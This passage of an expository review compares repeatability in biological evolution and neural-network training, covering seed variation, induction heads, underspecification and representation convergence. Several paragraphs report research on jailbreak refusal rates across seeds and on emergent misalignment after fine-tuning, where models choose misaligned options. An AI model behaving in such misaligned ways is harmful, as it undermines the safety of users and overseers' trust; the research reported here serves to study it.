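Manning-Coe's conference abstract, *Same features, different encodings*, covers three tasks, including one in which a network classified snapshots of a simple model of a magnet. The network learned to calculate the snapshot's energy along both paths, so the path affected the exact configuration more than the mechanism. But the tasks are simple, and energy is such a natural quantity for a magnet that one would expect a network to learn it along different paths. A task with several equally good mechanisms would be a harder test.

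A late transition also doesn't always happen. Gning and Dohmatob (2026), in *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon*, analysed a setting simple enough to solve mathematically. The network can first fit the training data through irrelevant features, then learn the relevant one, and only later do well on new data. Depending on factors such as the initial weights, the weight decay and the amount of data, it may instead do well early or never reach the target accuracy. They also found that different mechanisms can produce similar learning curves, so a sudden improvement alone doesn't show that the network has discarded its early circuits.

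### Induction heads arrive on schedule

The formation of induction heads in language models is an example of repeatable timing. An induction head is an attention head that continues repeated sequences. If A was followed by B earlier in the text and A appears again, the head makes the model more likely to predict B. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), Olsson and colleagues found that these heads form abruptly, after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of training. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) found that they appeared near step 1,000 of 143,000 in all seven Pythia models it examined.

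Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, found that the batch size B and the context size C, the length of text the model sees at once, are enough to predict the timing:

tokens before induction heads emerge ≈ e^13.26 × B^0.63 × C^0.38.

Doubling the batch size increases the number of tokens needed by about 55% but reduces the number of steps by about 23%, because each step uses twice as many tokens. The formula's predictions correlated with observations at 0.986 for models from 50 million to 7 billion parameters. Model size made no significant difference, and the timing varied little across three seeds. For Pythia's settings, the formula gives about 0.8 billion tokens, or step 390, which is earlier than step 1,000 partly because Aoyama and colleagues measure when the rise starts.

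No particular batch of data seems to trigger the formation of induction heads. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) reports that the examples that most influenced these heads were spread evenly over training, and that the heads still developed when the researchers masked 95% of the examples in the window when the heads normally emerge. The researchers suggest that evidence accumulates steadily until it reaches a threshold.

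The interpretability researcher Neel Nanda, commenting on Hebbar and Hubinger's post, counted this regularity as evidence against path dependence. He added that in his experience the timing is very sensitive to how a model encodes the positions of words. The regularity also applies more to the function than to the particular heads that perform it. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) found that in models with about a billion parameters, the number of induction heads settles early, but which heads fill that role keeps changing. One Pythia model did not have its full set of three until after 80 billion tokens. Early in training, a researcher could have correctly predicted that the final model would have the ability, but not which heads would perform it.

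### Language models from different seeds

van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, compared 50 pretraining runs, ten at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. The phases of training were highly consistent across seeds, and only two runs stood out as abnormal. The models' answers to multiple-choice questions were less consistent. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, agreement between seeds peaked at about 0.7 near step 1,000, then fell to about 0.5 and stayed there. If chance agreement is 25%, a score of 0.5 means that two models give the same answer 62.5% of the time.

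Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, followed the models' predictions for the next token in the same collection of runs:

| Steps | What happens between seeds | What the models are learning |
|---|---|---|
| 0–16 | Little change | Predictions are still nearly uniform |
| 16–256 | Rapid convergence | How common each word is |
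| 256–2,000 | Rapid divergence | How to use context |
| After 2,000 | Slow reconvergence in larger models | Further use of context, as induction heads form |

The loss fell throughout, so the models were improving even as they became less alike. The smallest models never reconverged, and even in larger ones the predictions for rare words ended further apart than they started. Agreement at step 256 would therefore be a poor sign that the destination was settled. At that point the models had learned only word frequencies, so their predictions could not differ much.

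Repeating a training run from the same seed doesn't necessarily reproduce the model. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) compared how often models of 1 billion parameters refused some 3,200 prompts designed to get around their safety training. Refusal rates correlated at 0.985 for two models built on the same pretraining run and at 0.814 for models from different seeds. When the researchers repeated a run from its original seed, the correlation was only 0.844. Graphics processors don't perform every calculation in exactly the same way each time, and these tiny differences seem to have produced most of the variation that a new seed produces.

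They also trained models that shared only their initial weights or only their data order with another run. Neither measurably raised the correlation. On this measure, random starting weights do not determine the outcome. Deliberately chosen starting weights, however, can affect it. When researchers used one round of training to find good starting weights for a second, performance differences between four network designs shrank greatly or vanished, although all four still did poorly on problems far from those used in the first round.

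For laboratories with similar recipes, the answer depends on whether they compare average behavior or individual responses. Models trained on different data correlated at 0.779, only slightly less than models trained on the same data. But the data explained about half of the variation in models' overall rate of failing to refuse, more than the pretraining run did. An identical recipe may therefore reproduce the average better than the individual responses.

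### Changing the data partway through

Researchers can test the other kind of sensitivity by deliberately changing the training data. *Rewriting History* (2025) describes a general method in which researchers take a saved checkpoint, change selected documents in the data that follow, and repeat the training from there. This resembles the experiment with copied networks, except that the researcher chooses the disturbance. In *Train Once, Answer All* (2025), changing 0.001% of the data during continued pretraining generally had no measurable effect on the model's behaviour. Two networks can end in different regions and still score the same on average, so this result is consistent with the single-weight experiment.

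Larger changes can last through later training. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) added synthetic documents in which AI systems behave well to the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters, so that these documents made up about 1% of the data. On questions with one aligned and one misaligned option, the share of misaligned answers fell from 45% to 9%. The advantage persisted after the models were trained to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests.

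The timing mattered less than it would in a strongly path-dependent process. After this later training, models that had seen the documents throughout pretraining chose the misaligned option 13.2% of the time, compared with 15.2% for models that saw them only in roughly the last 1% of pretraining, with about a tenth as many synthetic documents. The direction of an effect can also change. A model given extra documents about misaligned AI was more misaligned than the ordinary model before the later training but less misaligned after it. Tice and colleagues lacked the resources to repeat the runs with other seeds, so small differences, such as the two-point gap above, may be due to chance.

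*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) reports a clearer effect of timing. Sam and colleagues trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on harmless text, and added refusals and rewritten versions of harmful documents from 0%, 20% or 60% of the way through pretraining. With ordinary text generation, starting at 20% or 60% gave the safest models. When the model instead generated several continuations and discarded those it judged most likely to be harmful, starting at 0% was best. Earlier starts also gave models more safety data in total, but this can't fully explain the results, because the models with the most safety data were not consistently the safest. Sam and colleagues suggest that a model may absorb safety lessons more deeply once it has a general grasp of language, while learning to recognise harmful text benefits from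 practice throughout training.

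## Do networks with the same loss compute the same thing?

A low loss does not make two networks the same. In the PolyPythias runs, language models trained from different seeds went through a phase in which they improved while becoming less alike. Loss is an average, so two networks can have the same loss and make different mistakes. Researchers usually measure it on examples much like the training data, so it is also a poor guide to how networks handle unfamiliar ones.

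### Familiar data

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned 100 copies of the language model BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies started with the same pretrained weights and differed only in the starting weights of a small classifier on top and in the order of the training examples. On 9,815 new examples of the same kind, their accuracy ranged from 83.6% to 84.8%, and two copies gave the same label 93.1% of the time on average.

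Equal accuracy alone would not produce that much agreement. If two models with 84% accuracy made their mistakes independently, exactly one would be right on about 27% of the examples (2 × 0.84 × 0.16). The copies disagreed on only 6.9%. All 100 copies got the same 6,526 examples right and the same 526 wrong.

Networks that share no pretraining agree less, but still more than expected by chance. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, trained 50 ResNet-50 image classifiers that differed only in their random seed. Their average accuracy on ImageNet was 75.9%, and two of them disagreed on 16% of the pictures. If their mistakes had been independent, they would have disagreed on at least 37%.

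The remaining disagreement is useful to engineers, who often combine several networks into an ensemble. If three classifiers are each right 90% of the time and make independent mistakes, two or more of them are wrong on only 2.8% of pictures, so a majority vote is more accurate than any one of them. If they all fail on the same pictures, voting doesn't help. According to the review *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), ensembles of five networks are common, and adding more brings diminishing returns.

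Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019), in *Deep Ensembles*, investigated why different random starts are enough to make an ensemble work. Networks from different starts reached similar accuracy, but their predictions differed much more than those of networks saved during one run, and more than those of networks sampled from the weights around a single solution. Low-loss paths can join separately trained networks, but the predictions change considerably along the way. The order of the neurons can create a loss barrier between two networks, but it can't explain why their predictions differ, because reordering a network's neurons leaves its predictions unchanged.

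### Unfamiliar data

McCoy and colleagues also tested their 100 copies on sentence pairs designed to expose a shortcut, which is to treat a sentence as implying any other sentence made from its words. The shortcut gives the wrong answer for "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor", because the first does not imply the second. On pairs like this, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2%. The copies varied this much in only one of the six main categories of test sentences, the one in which this shortcut gives the wrong answer.

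Ordinary training data hardly penalise such a shortcut. If one example in 1,000 contradicts it, a model that always follows the shortcut loses 0.1 percentage points of accuracy, which would be too small to notice within the 1.2-point spread between the copies.

D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many models that do equally well on new data of the familiar kind. The earlier model with two weights that must add up to 1 is a minimal case, because its training example can't determine which input the model relies on. They tested their ResNets on altered pictures and on ObjectNet, a collection of photographs of everyday objects in unusual settings. They ran the same tests on 30 copies of a larger classifier, fine-tuned from one pretrained network:

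| Test pictures | ResNet-50: accuracy (standard deviation) | Larger classifier: accuracy (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

Accuracy varied about 24 times as much between ResNets on pixelated pictures as on ordinary ones, and a network's accuracy on ordinary pictures poorly predicted its accuracy on pixelated ones. On the unfamiliar pictures in ObjectNet, every ResNet had nearly the same average accuracy, but two of them gave different labels to 51% of the pictures.

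Ten models for detecting diabetic eye disease differed only in the random seed that set their starting weights for fine-tuning. Their performance varied more on images from a camera type absent from the training data than on the standard test.

Some failures on unfamiliar data don't come from underspecification. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks surgeons draw around suspicious spots. Because the marks predict cancer in the training data, using them improves accuracy there, and retraining with another seed would probably reproduce the flaw. If a flaw does vary with the seed, another seed can produce a better model at the same loss.

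Some variation between seeds is noise from using a limited test set. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports 1,000 fine-tunings each of a smaller and a larger BERT on a paraphrasing task. The smaller model's error rate had a standard deviation of 0.80 percentage points on the test set, but an estimated 0.21 with unlimited test data. For the larger model, the estimate was 2.08, down from 2.24 on the test set. Test-set noise of this size can't explain a range from 0% to 66%.

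### Barriers between strategies

The copies of BERT that use the shortcut seem to lie in a different region of the loss landscape from those that don't. Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, measured the loss along straight lines between fine-tuned text classifiers and found that the classifiers formed clusters, with low loss between members of a cluster and large barriers between clusters. On the sentence task, one cluster ignored word order, while another relied on syntax. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), dividing McCoy's 100 copies by linear connectivity gives essentially the same two groups as dividing them by their accuracy on the shortcut test.

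Lubana and colleagues argued in *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* (2022) that networks that are not linearly connected use different mechanisms. This can hold only after accounting for symmetries, because reordering or rescaling neurons can create a barrier between networks that compute the same function. Symmetries matter less for McCoy's copies, which started from the same pretrained weights and probably kept their neurons in the same order. A barrier between networks trained from scratch is much weaker evidence that they use different strategies.

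### Skills that only some runs acquire

Runs can also split into those that have a skill and those that don't. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), Zhao, Qin and colleagues trained small transformers from hundreds of seeds to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40 digits. At many model sizes, one cluster of runs could add the longer numbers and another mostly failed, with few in between.

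The researchers then reset the last attention layer and the output layer of a language model with 0.5 billion parameters, using 80 seeds, and continued training it on news articles mixed with multiple-choice exam questions. When questions made up 5% of the data, most runs scored near zero because they didn't answer in the right format. At 10%, the runs split into two clusters, and above 20%, all runs scored about as well as guessing or better. A model three times as large succeeded consistently at 10%. The clusters remained when the researchers measured loss on the exam questions instead of accuracy, so scoring each answer as right or wrong did not cause them.

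Adding data or parameters can therefore make a skill less repeatable before making it more repeatable, just as the outcome of neutral drift is least certain when half the populations have found an exit.

### Two ways to add on a clock

Networks can give the same answer to every question and still compute it differently. One example is modular addition, which wraps around as on a clock face, where 9 + 5 = 2. Zhong and colleagues found that small changes to a network's design or starting weights can lead it to learn a different algorithm for this task (*The Clock and the Pizza*, 2023). The two simplest algorithms both place the numbers around a circle, just as a clock places the hours 30° apart.

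In the Clock algorithm, the network adds the angles. The number 9 is at 270° and 5 is at 150°. These add up to 420°, a full turn plus 60°, so the answer is 2.

In the Pizza algorithm, the network finds the midpoint of the straight line between the two numbers and doubles its angle. The midpoint between 9 and 5 lies at 210°, so doubling it also gives 420°. For 11 and 3, the midpoint lies at 30°, so the answer is again 60°, or 2. The method fails if the numbers are exactly opposite, because the midpoint is then the centre of the circle, which has no angle. This can't happen if the clock has an odd number of hours. Numbers can still be nearly opposite, which weakens the signal, so networks combine several circles that space the numbers differently.

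Even if the Clock and Pizza algorithms both always give the right answer, we can tell them apart by the network's confidence. With the Pizza algorithm, confidence depends on the distance between the two numbers being added, while with the Clock algorithm it doesn't. Whether these are different mechanisms also depends on the level of description, because at a coarser level both networks turn numbers into positions on a circle and read off the sum.

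### Do representations converge?

A network's representation of an input is the list of numbers that one of its layers produces for that input. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed that networks' representations grow more alike as the networks become more capable, even when one network is trained on pictures and another on text. They called this the Platonic Representation Hypothesis and suggested that the networks are approaching a shared statistical model of the world.

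One argument is that fewer representations are adequate for many tasks than for a few. A network can discard the colour of the background if it only has to tell cats from dogs, but not if it must also describe the scene. This resembles the biological argument that more requirements leave fewer solutions. Even an unlimited number of tasks would not force two networks to represent an input with the same numbers, though, because later layers can undo a rotation of the whole representation.

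Researchers therefore compare how representations relate inputs to one another. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares the pattern of similarities among all the inputs. Mutual nearest neighbours finds each input's ten closest neighbours in each network and counts how many the networks share.

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that larger networks can score higher on such measures even if their representations are unrelated. For CKA, the score expected by chance grows roughly with the number of dimensions divided by the number of inputs, so wider networks look more alike. Depth also tends to raise the chance score, because researchers often report the best match among all pairs of layers, and deeper networks have more pairs. Two 48-layer networks have 2,304 pairs, compared with 144 for two 12-layer networks. The fraction of nearest neighbours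 that two networks share is much less sensitive to width. With 1,024 inputs and ten neighbours, the overlap expected by chance is 10/1,023, or about 1%.

To correct for both effects, the researchers shuffled which picture went with which text, recalculated the best match many times, and found the score τ that only about 5% of the shuffled results exceed. The calibrated score is

(observed score − τ) / (1 − τ),

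or zero if the observed score is below τ. An observed score of 0.40 with a τ of 0.30 becomes 0.14. They applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models and measured how strongly similarity rose with the language model's ability:

| Measure | Correlation with ability before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes distance (fit after the best rotation) | 0.89 | 0.39 |
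| Mutual nearest neighbours | About 0.85 | About 0.85 |

Gröger and colleagues conclude that networks converge on which inputs are neighbours, but not on the distances between them. They call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

Other researchers dispute how much can be concluded from the correction. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, argue that calibrating the maximum over layers can itself remove the trend in CKA, so global convergence remains an open question. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) notes that the global and local measures differ in what they compare as well as in scale. Part of the contrast in the table may therefore come from comparing rankings in one case and distances in the other.

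*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports that, among language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, untrained networks were more alike than trained ones, with a CKA of 0.864 compared with 0.612. Shuffling would not remove the similarity between untrained networks, because it depends on both networks receiving the same inputs. After training, the similarity was concentrated in the layers that process the input, which come before the layers that determine the answer.

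*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence "already overwhelming", but finds no consensus on what representations converge to. Even perfect convergence would not show what they converge to, because networks trained on similar data could share its gaps and errors. There is solid evidence that networks agree on which inputs are neighbours, but only weak evidence that they agree on the distances between inputs. We can't tell from either kind of agreement whether two networks will answer a particular question in the same way.

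### Neurons and features across seeds

Individual neurons seldom recur from one network to another. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2024) compared five GPT-2 models trained from different random seeds and found that only 1% to 5% of neurons consistently responded to the same inputs across models. But two networks may contain the same information and distribute it differently among their neurons.

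To look for such information, researchers train a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites each representation as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a learned dictionary. The dictionary also depends on a random seed, even when the model being studied stays the same. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026), 91.8% of the features in a dictionary of 512 reappeared after retraining with another seed, but only 54.5% did in a dictionary of 32,768. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) reports 93.3% for a dictionary of 15 features and cites a figure of about 30% for large ones. A feature may therefore be missing from a second model because the dictionary is unstable, rather than because the models differ.

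In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026) compared nine Pythia models with 70 million parameters, trained from different seeds. About 98% of the features in one model's dictionary had a match in another's. Yet using one model's dictionary to reconstruct another's representations was worse than always guessing the average. Applying a single rotation for each pair of models restored the reconstruction almost completely, which fits the earlier finding that aligning transformers requires rotations.

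The 98% match rate is puzzling because the rotations looked random. Random directions in 512 dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so a random rotation should have destroyed most of the matches. The successful reconstruction is better evidence of shared features than the match rate.

Networks that share features can still use them differently. McCann trained five small transformers to track nested brackets and used one network to predict how much removing each component would harm another. Even after alignment, predictions and results correlated at only 0.52 to 0.69. But *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) found that the large-scale organisation of small language models was very similar across random seeds, though some differences remained unexplained.

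### Does safety vary more than loss?

Loss and refusal rates have different units, so we can't compare their spread directly. We can instead ask whether the variation between seeds is large enough to hide the differences researchers want to detect.

The choice of random seed often makes little difference to a network's general ability. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) reports average benchmark scores of 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5 for three seeds of a model with 3 billion parameters. An extra training stage on artificial data raised these scores by 1.9, 1.9 and 1.7 points, so any one seed would have revealed the benefit. On a narrower test of grammar, the baseline varied by 1.6 points across seeds, and the extra stage appeared harmful with one seed and helpful with another.

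Refusals were harder to measure in Chang and colleagues' study of 150 models pretrained on 25 collections of data. One model's average rate of failing to refuse estimated its collection's average with a standard error of 3.44 percentage points, almost as large as the standard deviation between collections, 3.5 points. Comparing two collections using one model from each gave the wrong order 23.4% of the time. Using three pretraining runs per collection reduced the standard error to 1.99 points.

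The pattern of refusals was even more specific to the pretraining run. Chang and colleagues took 75 pretrained models and gave each the same safety training twice, with different seeds. They could identify which pretrained model a newly trained copy came from with 98% accuracy, using its responses to 50 randomly chosen prompts. Repeating the safety training preserved most of the pattern, but repeating the pretraining did not. This difference was somewhat smaller for the largest models, which had 1 billion parameters, than for models with 150 or 300 million.

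Small models trained with the same recipe can differ a lot in a single behaviour. *ufakzeka-1* (2026) describes a Turkish language model with 151 million parameters. Its developers ran the released model's recipe with three seeds, and the resulting models failed a test of how the model identifies itself 3, 9 and 18 times in 50 trials. If all three had a true failure rate of 20%, most counts would fall between 7 and 13, so chance in the test probably doesn't explain the whole range.

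Seeds also affect how much fine-tuning weakens a model's safety training. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports on models fine-tuned five times on each dataset, with only the seed changed. The models' harmfulness varied, sometimes substantially when the models also chose their words with some randomness. But large variation between seeds does not always reflect a real difference in behaviour. Van der Wal and colleagues found that measures of gender bias varied widely between seeds, which they attribute to unreliable benchmarks.

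The evidence on emergent misalignment is mixed. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports that only two of 12 open models became broadly misaligned consistently across seeds. The other ten needn't have varied widely, since a model that never becomes misaligned is also consistent. Misalignment usually appeared late, after the models had nearly finished learning the narrow task. But in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, misalignment mostly increased as training loss fell. Both findings can be true if the last small reductions in loss change behaviour a lot, in which case models with nearly equal losses may not be equally safe.

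*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) found that models with the same rate of misalignment on a standard set of questions can be misaligned in different ways. Researchers had fine-tuned these models differently, so the result doesn't show that changing the seed would have the same effect.

### Which levels repeat

Networks trained from different random seeds agree most closely in their average scores on data similar to their training data. They also give the same answers to most individual questions of this kind, though less reliably if they share no pretraining. Their behaviour can differ completely where the training data barely constrain it. This may be true of many safety-relevant behaviours, because ordinary text contains little information about when a model should refuse.

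It is harder to tell whether two networks use the same mechanism, because similarity scores are averages and can miss a difference that matters for only a few inputs. Networks with exactly the same mechanism would give the same answers on every input, so if two networks disagree on unfamiliar inputs, their mechanisms must differ somewhere, even if their representations look similar.

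## How far does the comparison between evolution and training hold?

In both evolution and training, scores repeat more reliably than exact configurations. This similarity is weak evidence of a common cause on its own, because describing outcomes more coarsely can't make them less repeatable in any system. The comparison is more useful if the same features of a landscape have the same effects in both.

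### Four pairs of concepts

| In evolution | In training | What they share | Where the match breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral network | Connected low-loss region | Change is possible without getting worse | Mutations jump between genotypes, while weights can take every value in between |
| Peak | Minimum | No small change is an improvement | A peak has a finite list of neighbours, while a minimum has infinitely many directions around it |
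| Mutation bias | Initialization | Some outcomes are more likely for reasons other than their score | Mutation bias acts in every generation, initialization only once |
| Recombination | Weight averaging | Two successful solutions combine | Recombination takes each site from one parent, while averaging creates values that neither parent had |

Initialization corresponds more closely to the starting genotype than to mutation bias. The parameter–function map is a network's closest equivalent to a lasting bias like mutation bias, because it makes some functions easier to reach throughout training. *Chance and Necessity in Evolution* makes a similar distinction for RNA. Mutations can change a sequence in any direction, but the genotype–phenotype map channels the resulting changes in shape along far fewer directions.

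Recombination and averaging can give very different results on the same landscape. In the earlier example with a loss of (xy)², averaging the solutions (1, 0) and (0, 1) gives a loss of 1/16. If offspring instead take x from one parent and y from the other, they are either (1, 1), with a loss of 1, or (0, 0), with a loss of 0. Selection can discard the (1, 1) offspring, while averaging produces only one network. Recombination also relies on both parents having the same gene at the same place in the genome. Separately trained networks don't have their neurons in a shared order unless researchers align them.

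### When is a point a trap?

A population or a training run is stuck only if every available direction is worse, which seems less likely the more directions there are. *Connections between physics, mathematics and deep learning* (2018) gives a simple version of this argument for networks. At a point where the slope is zero, the loss may curve up or down along each of D directions. If each direction were a coin toss, all of them would curve up with probability 2^−D, or about one in 10³⁰ for 100 directions. Nearly all the other zero-slope points would be saddle points, where the loss curves down in at least one direction.

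*Identifying and attacking the saddle point problem in high-dimensional non-convex optimization* (2014) draws on results for random smooth landscapes, where zero-slope points with a high loss are almost always saddle points and nearly all minima have a loss close to the lowest possible. If the same holds for neural networks, training runs could end in many different minima and still reach a similar loss. But the textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) cautions that the result rests on "quite strong assumptions".

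Fisher had reasoned similarly about evolution. *A framework for evolutionary systems biology* describes an adaptive walk that gets stuck in one dimension but continues in another, unless reciprocal sign epistasis prevents it or the landscape changes first.

Strong epistasis weakens the argument. In a house-of-cards landscape with 100 DNA letters, each genotype has 300 neighbours. If half of all genotypes are fitter than the current one, the chance that none of the neighbours is fitter is 2^−300, so the population can almost certainly continue. If only 0.1% are fitter, the population is stuck with a probability of 0.999^300, or 74%. If each step leads to a random fitter neighbour, the share of genotypes that are still fitter halves on average, so a walk gets stuck after a few steps. Doubling the sequence length doubles the number of neighbours but adds less than one step to the average walk.

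Such a walk usually stops far below the highest peak. If fitness is normally distributed, the average peak in this landscape is about 2.9 standard deviations above mean fitness, while the highest is about 16.

More directions help so little because each step gives nearly all the other mutations new random effects. A beneficial mutation that the population hasn't used yet may be harmful after the next step. With weak epistasis it would stay beneficial, so a longer sequence would offer more ways up. Loss landscapes are mostly smooth, and a direction that leads down usually keeps leading down for at least a short distance.

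Real sequences lie between these extremes, but their peaks can still be widely scattered. In *The adaptive landscapes of three global Escherichia coli transcriptional regulators*, the average distance between peaks was within 0.1 mutations of the average distance between randomly chosen genotypes.

### Blind mutation and computed gradients

Training computes the slope of the loss and follows it, while mutations arise whether or not they will help. Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, showed that this difference can disappear on average. Their procedure uses a single network rather than a population, and changes all its weights by small random amounts. It keeps the change if the loss falls, and sometimes even if the loss rises. In the limit of very small changes, this is equivalent to gradient descent with added random noise.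 The proof doesn't extend to more complicated schemes, where networks exchange information or mutations alter a network's structure.

Repeatability depends on individual runs, so agreement on average is not enough. The formulas of Whitelam and colleagues imply that, in a network with a million weights, the random part of each step is about 1,800 times as long as the average downhill part if the procedure accepts only changes that don't raise the loss.

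Larger mutations can also cross ridges. In the earlier example with a loss of (w² − 1)², gradient descent starting from w = 0.01 ends at +1. If random mutations have a standard deviation of 0.05, the first accepted mutation makes the weight negative about 40% of the time.

In *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (2026), Hoy, Wang and Pan compared two ways of fine-tuning a language model with 4 billion parameters. One, called GRPO, follows a gradient that makes the model's better answers more likely. The other, an evolution strategy, makes 30 randomly altered copies of the model, scores them, and changes the model by the average of their alterations, weighted by score. *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (2025) had reported that about 30 copies are enough for models of this size. After 100 steps on an arithmetic task, the evolution strategy reached 75.1% accuracy and GRPO reached 74.5%.

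The evolution strategy had moved the weights 87 times as far, in a nearly perpendicular direction. Yet accuracy did not collapse anywhere along the straight line between the two models. Most of the movement was a random walk in directions that hardly affect the task:

squared distance ≈ α²Td/N.

Here α is the learning rate, T the number of steps, d the number of weights and N the number of copies. With the values from the experiment, the formula gives a distance of about 87, almost exactly what Hoy and colleagues measured.

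This resembles drift along a neutral network, except that population size has a different effect. A population of N individuals produces N times as many neutral mutations as a single individual, but each has only a 1/N chance of spreading to the whole population, so the long-term rate of neutral change doesn't depend on N. The evolution strategy averages its alterations instead of picking one, so their random parts partly cancel, more so in a larger population. Its copies also all restart from the same weights at every step, so they never form the competing lineages that can make evolution more repeatable in larger populations.

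The drift did some harm, because changes that make no difference to one task can matter for another, as with hidden variation in a protein. Training on four tasks in sequence with the evolution strategy lowered the model's accuracy on a test of general knowledge from 77.5% to 73.8%, while training with GRPO raised it to 78.3%.

### When the environment changes

*Adaptive multiscapes* points out that a static landscape can't depict how populations adapt to changes in selection. Organisms cause some of these changes, as when some of Lenski's bacteria fed on acetate that others had released. The fitness of a genotype then depends on which other genotypes are present, so it has no single value. In ordinary training, the network doesn't affect the dataset used to calculate its loss. Reinforcement learning is closer to evolution in this respect, because the model learns from its own answers.

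An environment that alternates on a fixed schedule is easier to reproduce in both fields. García-Galindo and Ahnert (2025) simulated RNA populations under selection that alternated between two target shapes. As *A simple model captures key characteristics of biological non-deterministic genotype-phenotype maps* explains, one RNA sequence can fold into several shapes in different proportions. A single genotype can therefore do fairly well in both environments, which is a form of plasticity. García-Galindo and Ahnert found that this plasticity depends on neutral-set size (how many sequences produce the target shapes), the difference between the shapes, the mutation rate and the time between switches.

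*Dimensionless Controls of Plasticity Under Alternating Tasks* (Skriloff, 2026) applies this model to gradient descent. The tasks were Boolean functions with 128 possible inputs, like those Mingard and colleagues used. Skriloff chose 27 pairs of functions with low, medium or high values of neutral-set size, complexity and task disagreement. Neutral-set size here means the probability that random weights compute one of the two functions, and task disagreement is the share of inputs on which the two functions differ. Each network first learned one function and then alternated between the two. Skriloff tested each pair at six learning rates and six switching periods, with ten repeats of each combination, for a total of 9,720 runs.

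Skriloff measured how far a network stayed from doing both tasks perfectly, and how much its performance on the first task rose and fell in each cycle. The factors explained these shares of the variance, with both outcomes on a logarithmic scale:

| Factor | Distance from mastering both tasks | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|
| Task disagreement | 94.2% | 49.7% |
| Learning rate | 0.2% | 21.8% |
| Switching period | 0.3% | 13.5% |
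| Neutral-set size | 0.01% | 0.03% |
| Complexity | 0.03% | 0.01% |

Neutral-set size, which was important in the biological model, had a negligible effect. Skriloff suggests that an evolving population spreads out over its neutral set, while a training run occupies only one point and responds to the slope there. If so, neutral-set size should matter more when many networks train together or when training is very noisy. Nobody has reported a test of this prediction in the same setting.

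The narrow range of neutral-set sizes could also explain the result. The largest set was only about 36 times the size of the smallest, while the learning rate varied 316-fold. Among the most complex functions, the "medium" sets were at most 1.4 times as large as the "low" ones. The size estimates are also rough. They are all multiples of 0.000002, which suggests that Skriloff drew half a million random networks and found the rarest functions only about three times.

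Task disagreement has the largest effect partly because no network can give two opposite answers to the same input. Skriloff proved that the distance from mastering both tasks is at least √2 × (1 − 2^−r), where r is the fraction of inputs on which the tasks disagree. This minimum is 0.015 if they disagree on two of the 128 inputs and 0.41 if they disagree on half. An RNA molecule can't have two shapes at once either, but that limit doesn't depend on how different the shapes are.

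The learning rate multiplied by the switching period indicates how far a network can move before the task changes. An intermediate value worked best, and the best value was lower when the tasks conflicted more. Networks learned neither task well if they moved too little, and forgot the other task if they moved too far. Rago, Kouvaris and colleagues (2019) report a similar trade-off in evolution, where populations that adapt quickly follow short-term optima and have lower long-term fitness across environments. In *Evolution takes multiple paths to evolvability when facing environmental change*, the ability to adapt quickly evolved best when the environment switched about every 30 generations.

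The tasks are tiny, although smaller checks with other training methods and other kinds of input gave similar patterns. Plasticity also differs from repeatability, because networks could handle both tasks equally well whether they all used the same mechanism or each used a different one. The ten repeats provide a little evidence about how repeatable the scores are. The factors left 5% of the variance in distance and 15% of the variance in forgetting unexplained, and differences between repeats can account for at most those amounts.

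### Using networks to study evolution

In *Functional symmetry and reproducibility of the evolutionary process*, Bartsev (2026) used the analogy in the other direction, with small neural networks as stand-ins for organisms. Most had six neurons, all connected to one another, and 36 weights. They had to respond to one signal in a stream and ignore the others. At each step, the program made one copy by adding random changes to the weights and another by subtracting them, then kept the best of the original and the two copies. It stopped when the network made no more errors, so all the finished networks were equally fit.

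The solutions formed eight clusters for one task and 16 for another. A network with K hidden neurons has 2^K × K! equivalent versions, or eight when K = 2, because we can reorder the neurons and reverse the signs of their weights. The second task has twice as many because its two input neurons are interchangeable.

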